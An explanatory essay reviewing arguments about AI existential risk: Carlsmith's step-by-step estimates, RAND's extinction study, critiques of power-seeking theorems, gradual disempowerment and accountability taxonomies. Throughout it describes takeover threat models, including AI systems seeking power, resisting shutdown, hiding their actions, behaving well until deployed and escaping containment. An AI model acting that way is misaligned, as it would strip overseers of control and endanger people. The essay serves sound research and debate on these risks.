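This is close to an objection that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give probabilities as high as 99%, so dividing a claim into enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Carlsmith tried rewriting his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. But he was trying to keep his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps, so the agreement is only weak reassurance. A better test would be to give other people the short or the long version at random.

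The forum post *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint, that Carlsmith asks how we might fail to avoid a catastrophe instead of how we would reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks this biases estimates downwards, and mentions a similar objection from Nate Soares, who finds it more natural to see many separate ways for things to go wrong. If there are five independent routes to disaster and each has a 10% chance, the total risk is 41%, and every added route raises it. A long list of routes can therefore make doom look almost certain, just as a long list of required steps can make it look remote.

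Failures may also be correlated. Cappelen and colleagues point out that if AI systems are in conflict with us, both alignment and oversight become harder. Their formula allows for this, because each probability is conditional on the earlier stories having failed, but people may find it hard to imagine those failures fully when they estimate the probabilities.

For example, suppose safety is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, each of the four stories has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each story on its own then has a 50% chance of failing. But if the first fails, safety is probably hard, so the second's chance of failing rises to 82%. If that fails too, the third's chance is 89%, and if all three fail, the fourth's is 90%. The chance that all four fail is therefore about 33%. Someone who entered 50% for every story would get 6.25%, which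 is too low by a factor of about five.

A failure can also make the next one less likely. If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, governments might act to prevent a final loss of control. Carlsmith's 40% estimate for that last step reflects both this possibility and the fact that earlier precautions would already have failed.

### Could AI kill everyone?

Carlsmith's catastrophe doesn't require anyone to die, so he answers only part of Marcus's question. The 2025 RAND study deals with killing. Michael Vermeer led the study, working with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes their work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

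"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a 2025 RAND report, tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The researchers expected the hypothesis to hold because humans are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They looked for counterexamples involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of society, and they asked whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

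The team concluded that a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. It couldn't rule out extinction through pathogens or geoengineering, though both routes would be immensely difficult and couldn't happen by accident. To cause extinction, an AI system would need to have it as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep working after the society that supported it had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

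The four requirements are more informative than a bare "cannot be ruled out", which is also roughly what the academic review *Extinction of the human species* says about extinction from any cause. Researchers can check whether AI systems are getting better at hiding their actions, and engineers can check how long data centres would run without people. But the requirements don't give us a probability, and the team didn't try to estimate one.

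A system could have human extinction as an objective without hating people. Carlsmith points out that it could destroy them because they were competing with it for resources or trying to stop it.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that killing a population is easy once you control it, as many genocides have shown. It adds that an AI system in control could take its time, because it could have billions of years. This is a good objection to relying on how widely humans are spread, because a remote island offers some protection from a sudden disaster but much less from an AI system that is in control and has centuries to find it.

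The Observatory's reply makes the last stage of killing look easier, but it assumes that AI has already taken control. Two of RAND's requirements, control of physical systems and the ability to recruit people secretly, concern how AI would gain that control.

### Would AI seek power?

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that defenders of this idea haven't shown anything strong enough to justify expecting a catastrophe.

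David Thorstad separates three claims. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the third, much stronger claim that these agents would pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

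An AI system might not care about such things, because training can give it the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one system for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that mistakes like these will continue, but replies that the examples involve very simple systems and small errors, whereas a language model trained on most areas of human knowledge understands what people meant.

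As an illustration, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no, explaining that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives.

That answer is decent evidence against the old picture of a machine that causes disaster by taking instructions too literally, but weak evidence about what a system would do with real power. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower us would be unlikely to say so. A system could also understand morality without caring about it. In Carlsmith's example, a program built to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even if it learns what people mean by "good".

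Some researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power. The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, defines power as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the system's present state and R(s) is the reward for being in it. V* is the most reward the system could collect from s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the rewards the system might have. So a system has power, in this sense, if it is well placed to achieve whatever goals it may have. Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, states with more options give more power and keeping options open is the best policy.

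To see how the counting works, suppose a system can shut down or enter one of three rooms, and must then stay where it is. It gives each of the four outcomes a different value, and there are 24 ways to assign those values. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so three-quarters of the assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states in which the system counts sheep and can never leave. If there are nine such states and still three rooms, the system would choose Dreamland under three-quarters of the assignments. Defenders of the theorem can accept that most systems would choose to count sheep for ever, in which case we have an easy way to make AI safe. Or they can say that a sophisticated system would see all nine states as much the same. The second answer is more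 sensible, but it implies that we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

Thorstad also objects that the number of possible values is a poor guide to which ones a system will have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her, most ways of reordering his preferences would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to become one. Training, like upbringing, doesn't pick values at random. And even a system that resists shutdown may not have the goal of ruling the world.

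This is a convincing case against using the theorem to predict what real systems will do. It does less damage to Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that some deployed systems seek power harmfully in some situations, not that a wide range of them want world domination. Carlsmith also says the problem could grow "in aggregate". A thousand systems might each take a little more control than anyone intended, without any of them aiming for the combined result. Even if most systems behaved well, as in Thorstad's account, the exceptions could still be dangerous if they were powerful and the others couldn't contain them.

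The comparison with bank robbery has limits too. People restrain themselves partly out of conscience, but also because they live among others who are about as powerful as they are and can punish them. Carlsmith is not reassured by the human record, since intelligent people have committed atrocities, and he thinks it unwise to rely on the threat of punishment if AI systems become much more powerful than people. Cappelen and colleagues add that our efforts to control AI could give it a reason to resist, whatever its ultimate goals.

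Suppose Thorstad persuades you to halve two of Carlsmith's original probabilities, the 40% for safe systems being much harder to build and the 65% for harmful power-seeking. The total falls from 5.1% to 1.3%. That would settle the matter only if you thought a 1.3% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 was small enough to ignore. Thorstad himself concludes only that policymakers are more concerned than the current arguments justify, and that supporters of those arguments need to say much more about how particular systems learn and what they value.

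### What a list of steps can miss

Asking for a mechanism produces claims that people can test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as separate claims and examines each. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can investigate this in a laboratory. This matters because a system that knows when people are testing it could behave well until they deploy it. Researchers could also trace how their results change the overall estimate, which few experiments would allow with a bare P(doom). If the results raised Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems to 60%, his original total would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%.

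Some parts of such an analysis can't be measured. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where t is time. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed scale. The formula is a reminder to compare the two, but it can't be used to judge whether a gap of a given size is safe.

The larger weakness is that nobody can list every route. Even if RAND had ruled out all three of its physical routes, there could be a fourth. Yudkowsky has often answered demands for details by saying that a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. The comparison explains why a missing scenario isn't proof of safety. But we are confident about the chess game because beginners have lost to grandmasters many times, and we have no such record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence.

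Nobody can list every way we might survive, either. If Cappelen and colleagues added a fifth story called "something else" and gave it a 50% chance, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to 3.1%. Carlsmith also has a general doubt about his own scenario, because very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them had considered.

A list of steps can also mislead us into looking for a moment when AI seizes power. There may never be such a moment if people hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, and each handover may look like an improvement to the people who make it.

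## Asking when: one sudden event or a gradual decline

"When will AI destroy us?" can mean how soon the danger will come or how long the destruction will take. The two answers are independent. A takeover lasting one afternoon could happen in 2029 or in 2190, and a century-long decline could already have begun.

Some people expect a gradual decline to happen soon. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance, on top of the risk from other dangers, that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He put most of that probability in the 2030s and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

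Even this one forecast contains two dates, one when people give up control and one when the last person dies. Anyone who wants to prevent the outcome also needs to know the last date on which people could still change course, which may pass long before anyone dies.

### How small harms could add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways an existential catastrophe could happen. Decisive risk is the risk of one abrupt event, usually a takeover by a superintelligence that can reach almost every system people rely on. Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller disruptions from different AI systems weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

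Her example of accumulative risk, the "perfect storm", is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost everything people do. She describes five problems mostly separately, but each could leave society less able to cope with the next.

The first is manipulation. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda fill public debate until rational discussion is nearly impossible. People whom AI has manipulated once also become easier to manipulate again.

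Insecurity also grows as criminals break into household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Fake messages imitate friends and officials so well that people struggle to verify anything and may not believe a genuine warning about an attack.

These attacks would give governments a reason to watch people more closely. In the scenario, democracies and dictatorships converge on mass surveillance, trust in institutions declines, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching.

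The economy is also unstable. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. A universal basic income falls short because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and trade has split between a bloc led by the United States and another centred on China. People who are afraid to speak freely would find it hard to organise and demand help.

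Finally, governments and companies infringe basic rights through constant monitoring and discriminatory profiling. That weakens the open criticism that might have corrected the other problems.

The trigger is a cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, while AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

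Some invented numbers show why the earlier problems matter. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100, and each of the five problems removes 15% of its remaining capacity. It can then survive only shocks smaller than about 44. A blackout of size 60, which the society would once have survived after a few terrible months, now makes it collapse. The collapse would look like a sudden disaster, although most of the damage happened in the years before.

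Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives COVID as an example of a local crisis that spread everywhere. That explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent. The world recovered from COVID, partly because countries could share vaccines and supplies. A collapse would have to be permanent to be an existential catastrophe, and its permanence is the least convincing part of the scenario.

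### Institutions that no longer need people

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people can gradually lose their influence over the economy and public services without anything breaking down, while the economy grows and services improve. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts this loss of influence in the same category as accumulative risk, but the two would look very different to someone living through them.

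Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and cooperation, so they can't neglect people too badly without harming themselves. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

Workers can buy what they want because employers need their work and pay them for it. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work more cheaply, less money goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want. A company that insists on human oversight may lose customers to one that doesn't. People also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes it harder to do without the machines.

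Ideas have so far depended on people to survive and spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after its followers had gone. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, later models learned from those posts, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model.

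States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that rely mainly on oil revenue can often listen less to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might not, and it could also detect a protest before it began.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. *Dimensional Characterization* suggests managing the loss of jobs partly by making sure people's economic needs are met. But if most citizens live on government payments, they have lost their economic power over the state, which now controls their income.

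Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy and of political decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can't get basic necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction even if no AI system tried to kill anyone.

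The mechanism is plausible, but nobody knows how strong it is. Rich countries support pensioners who do little paid work, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But pensioners vote, younger workers expect to become pensioners, and Norway still needed its workers. These cases show that institutions can go on serving people they depend on less, but not what would happen if institutions hardly depended on anyone.

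Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is a forerunner of this account and has two parts. In the first, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure. Police forces, for example, reduce reported crime and make people feel safe, eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Society looks prosperous while people lose the ability to steer it. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

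In the second part, "going out with a bang", some AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them get it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a series of failures in automated systems. Once people can no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems have no reason to keep cooperating.

In the comments, Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, doubted that the whimper could last long. He argued that people who still had reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo much of the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano accepted that the gradual period might seem brief to an onlooker, with an AI takeover following perhaps a year or so later. He described that period in detail because he thought it was the last chance to prevent the disaster. On that view, the whimper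 and the bang are two stages of one catastrophe, and whether we call it sudden depends on which stage we treat as the start.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios are far too passive. He says that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only reinforcing feedback, in which each problem makes the others worse, and leave out the thermostat-like kind, in which a change provokes a response that limits it.

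Such responses have happened many times before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to sabotage training data. Jedlička expects that skilled professionals who lose their jobs to AI may organise better than earlier workers did. Public anger can change policy even if people blame AI for redundancies that bad management caused.

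Jedlička doesn't expect everyone to respond to AI in the same way. Some will work for AI companies or become attached to AI companions, and may defend the technology. Others will resent it for taking their work or limiting their freedom. The European Union, China and the United States also have different laws and institutions, so he doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world. He expects conflict, reversals and several possible futures instead of one smooth decline.

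People may also respond to transformative AI before it arrives. The "technological singularity" usually means a point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of such AI. The response must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests or a delayed law are not enough. A viral thread like Coxon's would count only if it changed what companies built or what governments allowed. A social singularity could prevent the technological one, and the prediction that prompted it would then turn out false.

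Part of this criticism is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and her notes discuss the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, regulation and revolution, and list many possible countermeasures. But Jedlička is right that resistance never changes the course of either scenario. In Kasirzadeh's account, for example, when citizens resist surveillance, governments increase it.

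The best reply is that resistance has usually worked because those in power needed the people who resisted, as they did in all of Jedlička's precedents. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after their 2023 strike partly because studios couldn't make new programmes without them. Strikers have no such leverage if a machine can do their work equally well. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that even the worst governments of the past relied on people, which limited what those governments could do and eventually helped to bring them down.

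Competition could also weaken resistance. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that give up some of the benefits of AI to fall behind those that don't, and Christiano expected the same of states that "put on the brakes". People may also not be angry until late in the process. In one of Kulveit and colleagues' simplified models, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything.

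Suppose people do all essential work today, their share falls by 5 percentage points a year, and a general strike can force a change of policy only while that share is at least 40%. They then have 12 years to act. A strike provoked by job losses in year 8, when the share is 60%, succeeds, but if generous payments keep people content until year 14, when the share is 30%, the same strike fails.

Jedlička could answer that people who expect to lose their power in year 12 may act in year 3. That possibility is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, but it doesn't guarantee that people will act in time. He accepts that a gradual decline could go on for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a government that crushed the unrest might end up stronger. So both sides can expect conflict and still disagree about whether it would come early enough to prevent disempowerment.

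### What would tell the accounts apart

The most useful evidence would come from attempts to take decisions back from AI. If hospitals, companies and governments can withdraw AI systems that perform badly without suffering much, that would suggest Jedlička's thermostat works. If such attempts fail more often as organisations depend more on AI, Kulveit and colleagues are more likely to be right. It would also help to know whether countries that restrict AI fall behind, since much of the argument about competition depends on it.

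Kasirzadeh's account would need evidence that society is becoming less resilient. She cites a 2009 review in which the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues describe how many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In a simple version,

x(t + 1) = a × x(t),

where x is the distance from normal and a is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after each month. If a is 0.5, one-eighth of the disturbance remains after three months. If a has risen to 0.9, nearly three-quarters of it remains. Researchers could look for a similar slowing after power cuts, market crashes or waves of false news. If society recovers from each as quickly as it did before, the harms are probably not accumulating in the way she fears. This method can't rule out a shock so large that even a healthy society would collapse, and no one has shown that it works for society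 as a whole.

We already have some evidence about individual skills. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks detected 21% fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they worked without it. The paper's mathematical model predicts that once AI is capable enough, human ability collapses rather than declining gradually, and can't easily recover. However, the model assumes that people need some existing ability in order to learn, which largely guarantees that result. The colonoscopy finding is worrying for patients, but it doesn't show that doctors couldn't retrain.

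People can also easily mistake ordinary reliance for disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, points out that deferring to an AI system isn't necessarily a problem. Most of us defer to pharmacists, for example. But the paper suggests a possible link to the larger danger, because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of team the same task and asking people which results they would endorse after careful thought. If the mixed teams won more business but produced results that people liked less on reflection, that would support one step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, though it would not show that the loss was permanent.

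### When it is too late

The choice of account also affects what we should treat as a warning, and what should fail to reassure us.

| | Decisive event | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | AI systems deceive testers or escape containment | Recovery from each crisis takes longer | Attempts to take decisions back from AI fail |
| False comfort | There has been no serious accident | Society survived the last crisis | Incomes are rising and crime is falling |
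| Too late when | A system can defeat any attempt to stop it | Society can't absorb the next large shock | People have lost their influence and every realistic way to regain it |

The last entry follows Sienicki and Sienicki, who call disempowerment permanent only if both losses occur. They imagine scoring human influence from 0 to 1, but a low score describes only the present. A country under military occupation might score 0.1 and be free again in five years, while one that had handed its army, courts and power stations to AI might score 0.4 and be unable to regain control.

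In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano described how delegating work to AI could become irreversible. Once people had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they would have no other way to get it done. AI systems whose goals conflicted with reversing the change would be doing almost everything in the world, and they could stop anyone who tried to reverse it.

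People might discover that they have lost control only when they try to use their authority. *What failure looks like* describes military leaders giving an order and finding that their automated forces ignore it. They had lost control earlier, perhaps years earlier. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also warns that armies could lose control in steps too small to notice. It suggests tracking human control over long periods, but acknowledges that researchers first need to define it clearly. Armies and ministries could test their dependence more directly by regularly switching their AI systems off, as hospitals test their emergency generators, to see whether they can still do their jobs.

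### Can anyone forecast the date?

A sudden event, such as an AI system seizing power, has a date that any survivors could agree on afterwards, even if nobody can predict it. A gradual loss of human influence may have no such date, and Christiano thought there might never be a moment when most people recognised that things had gone wrong. A forecaster who gives "2045" for gradual disempowerment therefore needs to say which loss of influence she means and how large it must be.

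Deadlines cause a related problem. Suppose people irreversibly lose control in 2090 and the last of them die in 2110. The correct answer to "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" is no, although by then nobody can prevent extinction. Long periods avoid this problem, which may partly explain why sceptics gave much higher figures when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years.

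If Jedlička is right about the importance of conflict, dates become even harder to predict. He cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who in 1978 imagined a crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will join if one person is already rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. Each person who joins triggers the next, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, the first person riots alone and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, and a survey of their opinions would probably not reveal the difference.

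Forecasters can still predict particular steps in a gradual decline. For example, they could estimate the chance that by 2035 some national government will order an AI system removed from its tax office and fail to remove it within two years. Howard's clairvoyant could answer that question immediately, and the answer would be known to everyone by 2037.

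## Asking who or what would be responsible

In the question "Will AI destroy us?", AI acts and people only suffer the result. But somebody has to build an AI system, and it can do little until somebody gives it work and the means to do it. "Will a few companies build something that kills everyone?" describes much of the same danger, but it prompts readers to ask why the companies are doing it and who could stop them.

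The same choice of words affects how people discuss smaller harms. An L.A. Times columnist writes that the US military relied on AI to pick a target in the Iran war, and that the bombing of that target, a primary school, killed as many as 180 people. If we say that AI bombed the school, the obvious remedy is a more accurate system, whereas saying that the military bombed it also makes us ask who approved the strike and how carefully they checked.

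The columnist concludes that we should worry about the humans and not the machines, arguing that everything an AI system does comes down at some level to human activity and that the systems that have supposedly run wild are still under their handlers' control. But the handlers could be responsible for a system without being able to control it. A camper who leaves a fire burning is to blame if the forest burns down, but he may be unable to put the fire out. Hubinger fears that people will build a system they can't control, and such a system would kill just as many people whether or not its builders were at fault.

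Mentioning only people can also hide harm that nobody planned. For example, Franzen's fear of humans who use AI to kill one another includes a planned terrorist attack but leaves out unplanned harm.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits someone. Misuse includes faking a video to disrupt politics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, so the remedies that come to mind are more careful engineers or tighter restrictions on criminals.

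"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" adds a third category, structural risk, in which technology changes people's situation so that even sensible people make dangerous choices. Its example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a war, though historians still argue about how much this mattered. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so the example fits neither of the other two categories.

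AI could have a similar effect on nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track its rival's missiles and submarines, the rival might fear losing them and strike first in a crisis. AI would then have made the war more likely, even if nobody used an AI weapon in it.

Structure can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

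Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would remain if one person had behaved differently. After an avalanche, for example, finding out why the slope was so steep may be more useful than finding out what set the snow moving. The answer can be mixed. In their own example, an engineer who insisted on keeping the brake enabled might have saved the pedestrian, but another team under the same pressure could have made the same mistake a month later. The pressure better explains why such crashes are likely than why this one happened.

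Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, develops the idea with concepts from the study of complex systems, where small changes can cascade and have disproportionate effects. He wants researchers to map and simulate how AI and social structures affect each other. An arms race is a simple example. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said his country would probably adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". If the adversaries reason the same way, each side's precautions give the other a reason to automate, and both end up with less time for human decisions. A simulation could show how fast this might happen, but the result would depend on how readily governments react to one another, which is hard to measure in advance.

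Calling a risk structural can also understate people's responsibility for it. In the comments on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took its author to mean that much of the danger comes from negligence, which falls between accident and misuse because the people responsible don't intend the harm but should have prevented it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" can still imply blame. People call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" much more strongly suggested that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

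A company under investigation might therefore prefer the word "structural". But pressure from competitors can explain why Uber's engineers switched off the brake without excusing them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) avoids part of this problem by treating competition and corporate indifference as amplifiers, which make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. On this approach, the Uber crash was an accident that competition made more likely, so we don't have to choose between calling it an accident and calling it structural.

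### Sorting risks by who is accountable

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, two AI researchers at Berkeley, put accountability first. They classify any harm that AI does to a whole society by asking up to five questions about the people who created the technology. The first "no" determines the type of harm, and five "yes" answers lead to the last row of the table.

| First question with the answer "no" | Type of risk | Example |
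|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group accountable for creating the AI? | Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many companies interact and crash the market |
| Did the group expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | Hate speech that a company generated to test its filters leaks and spreads |
| Did it expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | An email assistant learns to make its users anxious, because they then accept more of its suggestions |
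| Did it intend to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference | A company ignores its employees' warnings because the product is profitable |
| Was it acting for a government? | Criminal weaponisation | Terrorists build an AI system to attack the public |
| None | State weaponisation | A government deploys AI in a civil war |

The example in the first row happened in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from various companies took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage.

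Critch and Russell also imagine a free program that predicts whether a person will be arrested in the next year. Employers use it to reject job applicants, and some of the rejected people steal because they can't find work. The police use it too, so they investigate the unemployed more closely and arrest more of them. The program then learns from these arrests to predict that similar people will be arrested. Each employer's decision is small and seems prudent, but together these decisions help make the predictions come true.

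Critch and Russell's scheme covers every possible harm, but they admit that this alone proves little, since sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover them all too. Their categories are useful because they suggest different remedies. Diffuse risks call for someone to watch how the systems of many companies interact, because an audit of each trading company before the flash crash might have found nothing wrong. The maker of the email assistant should have measured whether users benefited as well as how much they used it. Wilful indifference calls for outside audits and systems that auditors can understand. In one of the paper's stories, an auditor clears a harmful company because nobody can work out what its software is doing.

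Suppose one company creates a misaligned superintelligence that kills everyone. Under this scheme, the outcome would count as worse than expected if the company expected no serious danger. But Coxon says the people now building advanced AI earnestly believe it could kill us all. If he is right, they expect a substantial risk but don't intend the harm, so extinction would count as wilful indifference.

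That label seems unfair to Hubinger, whose job is to prevent this outcome. Some executives would also object that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build the same system. This defence amounts to saying that no single company is accountable, which would move the risk to the first row. It also depends on the factual claim that one company's restraint would make little difference. That may be true of a company with five close rivals but not of one that is two years ahead, so an executive who relies on this defence should show which position the company is in.

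### What the existing lists of risks blame

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects the risks named in other people's classifications. The March 2026 edition contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents. To sort the entries, the team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, started with a 2016 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, tested it on samples, and revised it over three rounds until it needed no more changes. One reviewer then coded each entry by the entity that causes the risk, whether the result is intentional, and when it occurs, consulting colleagues where necessary. Of these entries, 1,480 contained enough information to code.

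| Factor | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI system 42%, people 38%, interaction between them or unclear 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, unclear 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

The most common combination, at 18% of the entries, is a risk that people cause intentionally after deployment, which is roughly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call misuse. Risks that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment, which are close to accidents, are second at 14%. Only 5% of the entries describe an AI system that intentionally does harm after deployment.

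The 42% partly measures how often writers make AI the subject of their sentences, so it doesn't mean that AI is to blame for 42% of the danger. The coders followed each document's wording and tried not to add their own interpretation. Suppose one writer warns that language models leak personal data, and another warns that companies train language models on personal data without permission. Both warnings may be about the same leak, but a coder would probably put the first under AI and the second under people.

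The shares also don't measure how likely or severe the risks are, and a danger that appears in ten documents can be counted ten times. Slattery and colleagues haven't yet tested whether independent coders would classify new risks in the same way. The coding by entity also has no separate category for structural causes. The repository's other classification, which sorts risks by subject, includes a race between AI developers, but the cause of that race still has to be coded as people, AI or "other".

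The coding gives a fair idea of what people have written about, and they have written little about the period before deployment. Slattery and colleagues warn that this could cause us to miss threats from development itself.

Causing a harm is also different from having a duty to prevent it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated how responsible various groups are for dealing with the repository's 24 kinds of risk. Developers of general-purpose AI had a median score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of these risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored similarly for most. Users and other members of the public were among the most vulnerable, but the experts mostly gave them 2 or 3 for responsibility.

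The study's definition of responsibility combined causing a risk, being able to reduce it and having an obligation to act, so these scores are not shares of blame. A government can score highly because it can stop a company, even if it had no part in what the company did. But the study does show a problem with incentives, since a developer that slows down for safety bears the disadvantages itself while most of the benefit goes to other people.

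### When a small group needs fewer helpers

The same experts estimated an 18% chance that concentration of power would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, and an 11% chance if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. The category covers unfair distribution of wealth as well as political control, so these figures are not the chance that somebody seizes a country. One participant called concentration of power perhaps the most "stubbornly persistent" risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

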